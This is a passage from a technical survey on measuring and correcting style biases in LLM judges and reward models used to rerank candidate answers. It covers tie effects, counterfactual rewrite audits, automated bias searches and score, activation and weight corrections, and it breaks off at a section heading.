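Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the two correlations can differ for an LLM judge. The study concerns quality rather than style, but the same arithmetic applies. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, each with four candidate answers from two sizes of Llama model. GPT-5 scored every candidate from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data.

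The main measure is recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

In one of Landesberg's examples, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so perfect selection would gain 0.16. If a judge gives all four the same score, selecting by that score is no better than picking at random.

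GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Most of the discrepancy comes from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The judge and the reference largely agreed on which prompts had good answers, but that agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. If scores and quality were normally distributed with no ties, recovery would equal this correlation, so even in that ideal case it would be only 27%.

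Landesberg attributes much of the remaining loss to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt had equal scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score. This loss probably comes more from the judge giving most good answers the same few scores than from having only 20 levels. In a simulation, cutting a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

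Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The pooled correlation overstated the performance of all five judges, but GPT-5.2 did far better than the rest, so the problem may be smaller with the newest judges. The results also depend on the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each pool in the main test, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart. An audit should therefore use the candidates the system produces. Landesberg ran such a test with four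 samples from one model and found a recovery of 2.2%, but it covered only 24 prompts.

Asking the judge, GPT-5, to compare two answers directly instead of scoring them separately recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, the judge nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were right. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

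The gain did not appear in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair. Recovery for GPT-4.1-mini was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, and for GPT-5 it was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the results are not conclusive.

Direct comparison may also increase a style shift. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that it strengthened judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), about 35% of direct comparisons reversed when irrelevant features that the judge favored were added, compared with only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. A builder who switches to direct comparison to eliminate ties should repeat the style audit.

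### When the tie-break has a style

When two candidates share the top score, which one the user sees often depends on a detail of the code, such as a function that returns the first maximum it finds. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined a system that answers questions about videos by majority vote. Of 1,837 votes, 49 were tied, and in each tie the system chose the option that had appeared first. Breaking these ties alphabetically would have changed the result in 26 of them.

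Breaking ties by taking the first candidate adds no style bias if the order is random, but it can if the order depends on style. Suppose the system lists candidates as they finish, and practical answers always finish before theoretical ones because they are shorter. Suppose also that 40% of candidates are theoretical, that the scorer has no style preference, and that exactly two candidates tie for first place on half of the prompts. The practical answer wins every mixed tie, and 48% of ties are mixed. A theoretical answer wins only when both tied candidates are theoretical, which happens in 16% of ties. Theoretical answers still win 40% of the prompts without ties, so their overall share of wins is 28%, and the 12-point drop comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

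Choosing the shortest or longest of the tied candidates has a more obvious effect on style and may not improve quality. When Landesberg used answer length to adjust the judges' scores, ties were broken and recovery rose by 2.6 points, but agreement between the judges' pairwise preferences and the reference fell by 3.7 points.

A random choice among the tied candidates avoids the problem. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) points out that the expected score of a random choice is exactly the average of the tied set, whereas a fixed rule lands above or below it depending on which candidates it happens to favour. The same is true of any style attribute, so a builder can separate the effect of the tie-break from that of the scorer:

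style shift = (average of the top-scoring candidates − average of the pool) + (winner − average of the top-scoring candidates)

Suppose that in the audit of 400 prompts, an average of 47% of the candidates tied for a prompt's top score are theoretical. The scorer then accounts for 7 of the 11 points. The other 4 come from the tie-break, and the builder can remove them by choosing at random among the tied candidates, without changing the scorer.

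## Deciding whether a shift is a bias

In the audit of 400 prompts, selection raised the share of theoretical answers by 11 percentage points. Some or all of that shift may be justified, because the theoretical candidates may have been better.

### Why the logs cannot settle it

A gap between the average scores of theoretical and practical candidates in the same pools doesn't by itself show that the scorer favors theory. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point for sound advice and nothing for being theoretical. If 70% of the theoretical candidates are sound and only 50% of the practical ones are, the theoretical candidates will average 0.2 points more. A scorer that ignored soundness and gave every theoretical answer a bonus of 0.2 would produce the same gap.

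Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the attribute under study varies together with something else that affects the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scorer that seems to penalize negative reviews but actually penalizes typos, which happen to be more common in the negative ones. A builder can adjust only for attributes they have measured, such as length and accuracy. Confounding can also hide a bias. If the practical candidates are usually better and the scorer is biased toward theory, the two effects may cancel and leave no shift.

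### Rewriting each answer twice

Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem by holding everything else fixed. The quantity of interest is then:

effect of theory = average of ( score of the theoretical version − score of the practical version )

Each candidate exists in only one version, so a language model has to write the second. The simplest design compares the original answer with its rewrite, but language models also tidy up the text when they rewrite it.

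Reber and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters, using an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither contains typos.

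Their procedure, RATE, always compares two rewrites. For theory it would run as follows:

1. Label each answer as theoretical or practical.
2. Have a language model rewrite it in the other style and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back into the original style.
4. Score both rewrites, ignore the original, and subtract the practical version's score from the theoretical version's.
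5. Average the differences, first separately for answers that began as theoretical and as practical, then together, weighted by how common each kind is.

The averages are worth keeping separate, because adding theory to a script may raise its score by more than removing theory from a lecture lowers it.

RATE rests on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that it corrects typos as often when making an answer theoretical as when making it practical. The second is that side effects simply add to the score, so that a corrected typo is worth the same in a lecture as in a script. The difference between the two rewrites is then:

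(effect of the style) + (effect of one set of side effects) − (effect of another set)

The last two terms have the same average, so they cancel over many answers. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these assumptions. They also found that, for several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than this estimate did. They suggest that the reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of comparing simple averages.

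### When the content has to change too

The method works well for typos and tone but badly for attributes that nobody can change without changing the content, and theory is close to the worst case. A rewriter who turns the script for the late colleague into a lecture must drop the private meeting, the opening line and the date for a half-finished version, which are most of the help. A rewriter who turns the lecture back into a script has to invent a new opening line, perhaps a worse one. The side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the first assumption fails.

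Reber and colleagues saw a milder form of this when rewriting text to change its sentiment. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes had become one about whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". They checked for such cases by reading the rewrites, and used only datasets where the attribute made sense for every answer. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

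A builder can reduce the problem by asking the rewriter to keep every piece of advice and change only its phrasing, so that "let him name the next date" becomes "people keep to dates they choose". The instruction should include the sentence test for theory, since the instruction's wording in effect defines the attribute. People can then discard pairs whose two versions no longer make the same points. The remaining pairs differ less than a real lecture and a real script do, but more of their difference is style.

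The builder can also accept that the versions differ in quality and measure the difference by showing the same pairs to people. If the theoretical version has lost something useful, both people and the scorer should rate it lower.

### Comparing the scorer with users

Suppose the builder has 400 pairs. The scorer prefers the theoretical version in 62% of them, and users prefer it in 45%. Log-odds put the two percentages on a scale where they can be subtracted:

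log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

This inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to give the score gap that would produce a preference of p. The gap is +0.5 for the scorer and −0.2 for the users, so the bias is 0.7. The bias is larger than the scorer's own preference because users slightly prefer the practical version, as a scorer without the bias would. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise say that their skew rate should match the human rate and need not be 50%.

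| Scorer prefers theory | Users prefer theory | Bias towards theory |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 45% | +0.7 |
| 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 62% | 75% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 30% | +0.8 |

The scorer in the third row usually picks theory but still undervalues it. The scorer in the last row looks neutral but has the largest bias. Real reward models come close to the last row on jargon, where the percentages reported earlier imply a bias of about 1.2.

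The estimate of 0.7 is imprecise. If the scorer's and users' choices are independent, its 95% interval is about 0.4 to 1.0 with 400 pairs and 0.1 to 1.3 with 100. Like the skew rate, the estimate does not reflect the size of the score gaps, so the builder should also record the average gap. The 0.7 is in the score's units only if the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

Errors by the rewriter can also look like a style bias. Suppose the rewriter tends to add bad advice when it makes an answer practical, and users notice this but the scorer doesn't detect it. Users will then choose the theoretical version more often than the scorer does. The scorer will seem biased towards practical answers, but the difference will come from its failure to detect bad advice.

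### Whose judgement is the standard

The 45% came from users, and a different group would probably have given a different number. Users know what they wanted from the answer but are less able to tell whether it is correct, and they may choose one that flatters them or sounds clever. Experts can catch a script that would backfire, though an expert on motivation may enjoy theory more than the person whose colleague is late does.

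Paid raters are the usual compromise. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited them online for four of their five attributes and asked for a written reason with each choice. These reasons can reveal pairs in which the rewriter introduced an error. But paid raters don't have the problem the user asked about, so they may judge the answer as a piece of writing.

Later outcomes are closest to what the user cares about, but they are slow to measure and depend mostly on things other than the answer. Suppose 40% of users who get the lecture later report that the colleague has improved, compared with 45% of those who get the script. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,500 users in each group, all randomly assigned and all reporting back. Few builders can do this for every attribute, but it might be worth doing once to find out whether users' immediate choices predict later outcomes.

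For most rerankers, a reasonable standard is to have experts remove pairs in which either version is wrong or harmful, then let users choose between the versions in each remaining pair. This limits experts to judging errors and harm, which they can do, and leaves matters of taste to the people who have to read the answers.

The standard should also vary with the prompt. Suppose half of the 400 pairs answer requests for advice and half answer requests for an explanation, and the scorer prefers theory in 62% of both:

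| Type of prompt | Users prefer theory | Bias towards theory |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 30% | +1.3 |
| Explanation | 60% | +0.1 |
| All | 45% | +0.7 |

Almost all of the bias is in the advice prompts. A builder who assumed a bias of 0.7 for every prompt would correct the advice too little and make the explanations less theoretical than students want.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

All of this assumes that somebody thought of testing theory. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that proposes its own attributes, and ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. For an attribute A they define:

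R(A) = average over pairs of ( score with A − score without A )

J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

A shift A is a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not (J(A) < 0.5).

The search covers 20 types of prompt. Six open models write the answers. A language model then reads several scored answers to the same prompt and lists features that go with high scores. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't just list well-known ones. A second model rewrites answers to add each feature. The search keeps the features with the best combination of high R and low J, generates variations on them, and repeats. Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies, and removed duplicates and harmless features by hand.

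This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 prompt types. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. The test required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters.

The strangest confirmed bias was for putting three spaces between words, which a person working from a checklist would probably never have tried. On questions about politics, the extra spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred them in only 2% of pairs. A single answer with a typo led the search to this bias. Typos and doubled words lowered the score, but the next variation, extra spaces, raised it.

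The effect of the spacing depended heavily on the prompt. It was +2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed, about zero when they wanted emotional support with relationship problems, and −3.7 points when they wanted help drafting a workplace email.

This bias hardly matters for a reranker, because none of the sampled answers had triple spacing. Wang and colleagues say that a language model trained on the reward model's scores might not learn such biases either, since the text is so far from what it normally writes. A builder should therefore prioritize attributes that vary within their own pools. The search is also better at finding these. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases, and the search proposed the right attribute most often when a good share of the sampled answers had it and a good share didn't.

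Invented details are a more serious problem. On questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they had the rewriters add specific false details of any kind. This raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the rewritten answers in only 16% of pairs. An attribute that the search finds may describe the bias too narrowly, so it helps to read the pairs.

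The candidate closest to theory was the use of technical vocabulary and concepts from cognitive psychology in answers to questions about the model's own consciousness. The judge preferred answers with this feature in only 21% to 29% of pairs, but the reward model's preference was not significant, so the candidate was not confirmed. The score rose by 2.2 points with GPT-5 mini as the rewriter, but by only 0.4 and 0.2 with the other two. The search had used GPT-5 mini alone until its final stages, which favours candidates that do well with that rewriter. A builder using only GPT-5 mini would have reported a strong preference for jargon. A related candidate, short explanations of technical terms in brackets, passed with gains of 1.5 to 2.2 points.

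Before the search, Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features directly. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Testing only the varied prompts would not have revealed this preference, which could be entirely justified, since people following a guide may well want numbered steps.

Most of these tests compared the original answer with a single rewrite, without RATE's correction. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to fix mistakes, and an LLM grader gave most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended attribute. Using three rewriters helps if their side effects differ, but not if all three tidy up the answer in the same way.

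### Using right answers as the standard

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in LLM judges without relying on another judge's preferences. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is better. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of the biases. If the judge under test prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate, and the teacher looks for new biases in these explanations.

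Each new candidate is then tested on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The teacher adds the attribute to the wrong answers, and the candidate counts as a bias if the judge makes more mistakes than before. This test found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. Within the Qwen2.5 model family, the larger judges had fewer biases.

However, any increase in mistakes is enough for a bias to be accepted, which is too lenient. For the judge Qwen3-8B, the accepted biases include one that raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. Some of the 14 to 48 accepted biases are probably noise.

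Lai and colleagues also argue that longer answers don't explain the extra mistakes, but their check doesn't rule out length. On a different set of pairs, their rewrites raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Either the added length caused most of the increase, or the cuts removed the material that was misleading the judge.

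For the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list includes a "practicality bias", defined as favouring hands-on examples over theoretical or general explanations even when the question doesn't call for them. This is the most direct published evidence on whether judges favour theory or practice, and it suggests they favour practice. But that judge got 48.6% of the unaltered pairs wrong, which is close to guessing, and its list also includes biases towards complexity and formality, which could favour a lecture.

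Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. Exploiting a bias towards "educational value" raised its error rate by 9 points, and exploiting one towards "actionable information" raised it by 5. With 620 pairs, these figures are too close to rank with much confidence, and the questions covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both lectures and instructions can evidently cause this judge to make errors, but these results don't show which it would choose for the late colleague.

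### How far to trust a judge in the search

Correct answers are a better standard than an LLM judge, but advice questions seldom have them. A search on advice prompts therefore usually relies on a judge, as Wang and colleagues' search did, and the judge's own biases limit what the search can find. If the reward model and the judge both favor vague answers, J is above 0.5 and the search discards vagueness as a candidate bias. This is a real risk because vagueness is one of the attributes on which LLM judges differed most from people.

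Requiring the judge to prefer answers without the attribute also excludes preferences for merely useless attributes. The reward model scored answers about 0.9 points higher when they ended with "Hope this helps!". The judge showed no preference, at exactly 50%, so this did not count as a bias. Yet if the phrase does nothing for the user, the entire 0.9-point preference is unjustified, and it could easily decide which of two good answers is chosen.

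The judge can be wrong in the other direction too. One of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting that people who believe in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress. The reward model scored replies with this suggestion 2.5 to 3.2 points higher, but the judge preferred them in only 17% to 26% of pairs. The suggestion looks out of place in some of the published examples, such as a reply about whether the rapper Tupac is still alive, but a clinician might find it appropriate in others.

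He and colleagues use human preferences earlier. From 50 pairs of answers per reward model, they keep an explanation as a possible bias only if people preferred the answer the reward model didn't, and if the explanation passes a test in which they add the feature to one answer and remove it from the other. This ties each possible bias to a real disagreement with people, but it leaves few cases to examine. A reward model that disagrees with people on a fifth of the pairs yields only ten.

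A builder can combine the approaches by using an LLM judge for the search and people to confirm the results. The search by Wang and colleagues tried 320 attributes for each type of prompt, far too many for human raters. Having three raters judge 100 pairs for each of the 17 final attributes would take 5,100 judgements, which is affordable. The builder should include the attributes on which the judge showed no preference, and add theory to the list even if the search doesn't propose it.

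## Correcting the scorer

Once a builder knows the size of a style bias, the easiest correction is to subtract it from the score. Editing a reward model's internals or retraining it takes more work and requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. That rules out both methods for a closed scorer, such as a commercial LLM judge, which a builder can only query.

| Correction | What it takes | Works with a closed scorer? |
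|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed amount for the style | A style label for each candidate and a measured bias | Yes |
| Estimate the amount by regression | The same labels and a few hundred scored answers | Yes |
| Remove the style from the activations | A few hundred examples | No |
| Edit the last layer to suit each dataset | A large set of preference pairs, used once | No |
| Retrain on constructed pairs | New pairs and several GPUs | No |

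### How much to subtract

In the two-style example, 40% of candidates are theoretical and the scorer adds 0.5 to their scores. Users slightly prefer the practical version of an answer, which on the same scale is worth −0.2 to a theoretical one. Subtracting a fixed amount from every theoretical candidate gives these results under Gumbel noise, if the two styles are otherwise equally good:

| Amount subtracted | Remaining bonus for theory | Theoretical winners, N = 8 | Theoretical winners, very large N |
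|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 36% | 35% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 30% | 29% |

The builder has to subtract 0.7, the full bias, from the scores of theoretical answers, because a scorer that matched users' preferences would score them 0.2 points lower than practical ones. Subtracting only 0.5 would restore the 40% share that theoretical answers have in the pool, and an audit would then find no style shift, but that share only reflects how the language model writes.

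The 95% interval for that bias ran from about 0.4 to 1.0, and subtracting those amounts would give theoretical shares of 42% and 29% in large pools.

Subtracting a single amount also ignores differences in bias between types of prompt. The bias was 1.3 for advice requests and 0.1 for explanation requests. If 40% of candidates are theoretical in both groups, subtracting 0.7 everywhere brings both to 35%. Subtracting the right amount for each group gives 23% for advice and 50% for explanations, but the system then has to recognise the type of prompt.

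These amounts apply only to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that preferred answers outscored rejected ones by an average of 20.2 points with one reward model and 2.8 with another. Subtracting 0.7 would hardly affect the first model's choices but could change many of the second's. On an unfamiliar scale, a builder can measure the score gap between the two versions in each counterfactual pair and subtract the amount that 45% of the gaps exceed. The corrected scorer then prefers theory in 45% of the pairs, as users do.

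Subtraction also requires a label for every candidate before the system can choose an answer. Counting characters takes almost no compute, but labelling answers as theoretical or practical takes an extra model call per candidate, and the labels contain errors. The labeller in the earlier example recognised 90% of theoretical answers and wrongly marked 15% of practical ones as theoretical. Subtracting 0.7 from every answer it labels theoretical lowers the scores of theoretical answers by an average of 0.63 and those of practical answers by 0.11, so the correction is only about 0.53.

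When an LLM judge gives many equal scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's main test, even a tiny correction can decide the winner. If a theoretical and a practical candidate tie for first place, subtracting 0.01 from the theoretical one's score makes the practical one win every time. Averaging several scores for each candidate before subtracting would break many of these ties.

### Estimating the correction from the scores

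Counterfactual pairs take work to build. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from ordinary scored answers instead. They treat each score as a sum:

score = quality + bias(c)

Here c is an attribute, in most of their tests the answer's length in characters. They assume that quality does not depend on c on average. Any trend in the scores as c changes must then be bias, and the builder can subtract it:

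corrected score = score − expected score of an answer with that value of c

The simplest way to find the expected score is a linear regression, which fits one straight line through all the scores. Huang and colleagues use a local regression, which can follow a curve. For each answer, it takes the answers closest in length, gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a line through their scores. The line's value at that answer's length is the expected score. The method then refits the line with less weight on scores that lie far from it, so that a few odd scores don't distort the result. This can describe a scorer whose scores rise with length up to a point and then fall. With a yes-or-no label such as "theoretical", there is no curve to fit, and the estimated effect is the difference between the average scores of answers with and without the label.

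Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is better. Local regression raised the average RewardBench score by 2.9 points, or 3.1 when they applied a fixed length penalty first. No model lost more than about one point. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

On its own, the fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character lowered that correlation only to 0.21. It was too weak for some models and biased others toward short answers. Regression avoids both problems because it sets the size of the correction from the model's own scores. It also corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

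The gain in accuracy probably overstates the benefit. The shorter answer is the correct one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in 90% of those in its hardest chat category. Any correction that penalises length therefore has an advantage on this benchmark.

The method also works with closed LLM judges. AlpacaEval, which ranks language models, originally had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and used the probability of each verdict. Huang and colleagues converted these probabilities to log-odds and subtracted the trend associated with the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected ranking agreed with human rankings about as well as AlpacaEval's own length-corrected version. A judge that doesn't provide probabilities would have to repeat each comparison several times to estimate them.

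Correcting several attributes at once is harder. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the RewardBench score by 1.9 points. Correcting for formatting and length together raised it by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two attributes overlap, which their method doesn't take into account.

The method needs one change for a reranker because the regression pools answers to all prompts and can treat differences between prompts as bias. In the earlier example of philosophy questions, it would penalise theoretical answers to every question and create a bias against them. To avoid this, the builder can subtract each prompt's averages before fitting the line, as for the within-prompt correlation.

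### When the style carries information about quality

Removing differences between prompts doesn't make the main assumption true. In the earlier example, the scorer gave 1 point for sound advice and nothing for style, but theoretical candidates averaged 0.2 points more because 70% of them were sound, compared with 50% of practical ones. A regression on style subtracts that gap as if it were bias, so a sound theoretical answer scores 0.8 while an equally sound practical one scores 1.

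If half the candidates are theoretical, the correction lowers their share of winners from 54% to 49% in large pools with Gumbel noise. It also slightly lowers the share of winners that are sound, from 80.3% to 79.6%, and gives the scorer a style bias it didn't have before. An audit would still count the correction as a success, because the style shift almost vanishes. The loss of sound winners would be larger if the scorer couldn't detect sound advice directly and used style as a proxy.

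Huang and colleagues allow for this with a constant γ:

corrected score = score − γ × estimated trend

The right γ is the bias divided by the trend. In the soundness example it is 0, because none of the 0.2 gap is bias. In the two-style example the trend is 0.5 and the bias is 0.7, so γ should be 1.4. The best average result on RewardBench also happened to be at γ = 1.4, because the shorter answer in that benchmark is usually better. Finding the right γ requires user preferences or known right answers as well as the scores.

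*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* contains a clear case of overshooting. It tested both of these length corrections on two reward models, using RM-Bench. The better answer is the more stylish one in that benchmark's easy pairs and the less stylish one in its hard pairs. A scorer that ignored style should do about equally well on both.

| Scorer | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
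|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM with fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM with local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX with fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX with local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% |

Local regression almost balanced GRM, but it made FsfairX, which had favoured stylish answers, penalise them instead. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a builder who looked only at that figure would have missed both the original bias and its reversal.

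The same work also used the reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, which is close to what a reranker does. GRM's highest-scoring answer was longer than its lowest-scoring one in 54.9% of cases. The fixed penalty lowered that share to 25.7%, replacing a slight preference for long answers with a strong one for short answers. With local regression, the share was 52.7%.

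### Removing a style from the activations

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer turns these into a score. Fein and colleagues remove the part of the activations that encodes a style. For length, they took verbose and concise right answers to the same questions, averaged the activations of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. The activations h of any new answer then become:

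h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the answer's activations h lie along the style direction p, and α, normally 1, sets the strength of the correction. If the last layer is linear with weights w, the correction lowers the score by α(p·h)(p·w). This method therefore also subtracts from the score, but it measures style from the activations, so the builder doesn't need to label candidates while the system is running.

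The correction worked well on newer reward models that penalised long answers. One of them preferred a verbose right answer to a wrong one only 56.2% of the time, and the correction raised this to 75.5%. Its accuracy with concise right answers stayed at about 82%. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, and the correction lowered its accuracy with verbose right answers from 83.7% to 46.6%. This closed the gap between verbose and concise answers but left the scorer useless for these problems, because it was already at chance when the right answer was concise and had almost no signal other than length.

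The correction barely changed general accuracy, lowering the RewardBench 2 average from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 candidates for general instructions, the average within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value, a larger reduction than Huang and colleagues' pooled regression achieved. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

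Fein and colleagues fitted new directions for the general instructions on 293 similar prompts instead of reusing the ones from mathematics. A builder correcting for theory should likewise take examples from the kinds of prompt their users send.

Correcting a scorer too strongly can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and recorded which label each reward model preferred. Ideally, a model would prefer high confidence when the answer is right. The table gives the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness for two of the models.

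| Strength α | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The first model had a crude preference for confident answers, and removing it doubled the correlation. The second model's preference already carried information about correctness, and fully removing it destroyed most of that information. A builder therefore has to choose α separately for each scorer, using cases with known answers.

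The method failed on sycophancy. In one reward model, removing the direction for agreement cut its acceptance of users' correct suggestions on mathematics problems from 96% to 28% and raised its acceptance of wrong ones from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals. Correcting for how theoretical an answer is may have the same problem, since an answer can't become much more theoretical without changing what it says.

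The causally motivated intervention, published in April 2026, edits individual neurons throughout the network to estimate the score each answer would get if all answers were equal in the unwanted attributes. Using 500 RewardBench examples, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores answers, the method holds these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the network, at their median values so they can't pass on differences between answers.

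The effects were small. GRM's accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while its accuracy on easy pairs fell by half a point. FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs fell slightly, and the share of longer winners among the five answers stayed at 63%. The tuning selected only about 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, compared with about 21,000 in GRM, which may explain the difference. The method avoids the large reversals that regression can cause, partly because its corrections are so small.

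Most of the neurons the search found were in the network's early layers, which is consistent with features that a program can count. It is not known whether a similar search would find neurons for theory, which depends on what a sentence means.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

All of these methods require the builder to choose the attribute in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that prepares corrections for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, and then selects among them for each new dataset.

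BiasReducer first trains a small network on a set of 80,000 preference pairs to read each attribute from the reward model's activations. Natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites teach the network what each reading should mean. For each attribute, the method then finds the direction C in which the activations change as the reading changes, and edits the weights w of the last layer:

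w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 1, moving an answer's activations along C no longer changes its score. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping any drop in accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit.

On a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edit or combines several. This requires only answers and their scores, not labels for which answers are better. It made the same selection as with the full dataset in 89% of trials with 100 examples and in 97% with 200.

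Liu and colleagues tested it on Arena-StyleConflict, a set they built from recorded human choices in which style and human preference point to different answers. Combining edits raised accuracy for all five reward models:

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
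| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

Two methods that retrained the same models averaged only 37.6% and 37.0%. Choosing edits for each dataset also helped. One edit chosen this way gained 15.7 points and several gained 18.0, while the single edit that did best on the original preference data gained 10.1 here.

At 50.8%, the corrected models still scored the more stylish answer higher in about half of the conflicts. A test made up only of conflicts also can't detect overcorrection, because a scorer that always penalised style would do very well on it. The limit on lost accuracy when choosing λ gives some protection against this, but a builder should also test pairs in which the more stylish answer is the better one.

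Accuracy on the other two benchmarks rose by an average of 8.3 points for the hard pairs of RM-Bench and 6.9 points for Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues also used one edited model to choose among 16, 64 and 256 candidates. The selected answers were less verbose and less sycophantic, and an LLM judge rated their quality about the same.

BiasReducer adapts to how a scorer behaves on a dataset but doesn't account for what its users want. If the scorer adds 0.5 to theoretical answers for both advice and explanation prompts, a version extended to theory would measure the same dependence in both. It would therefore not correct advice more strongly, although users want much less theory in advice.

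### Retraining on constructed pairs

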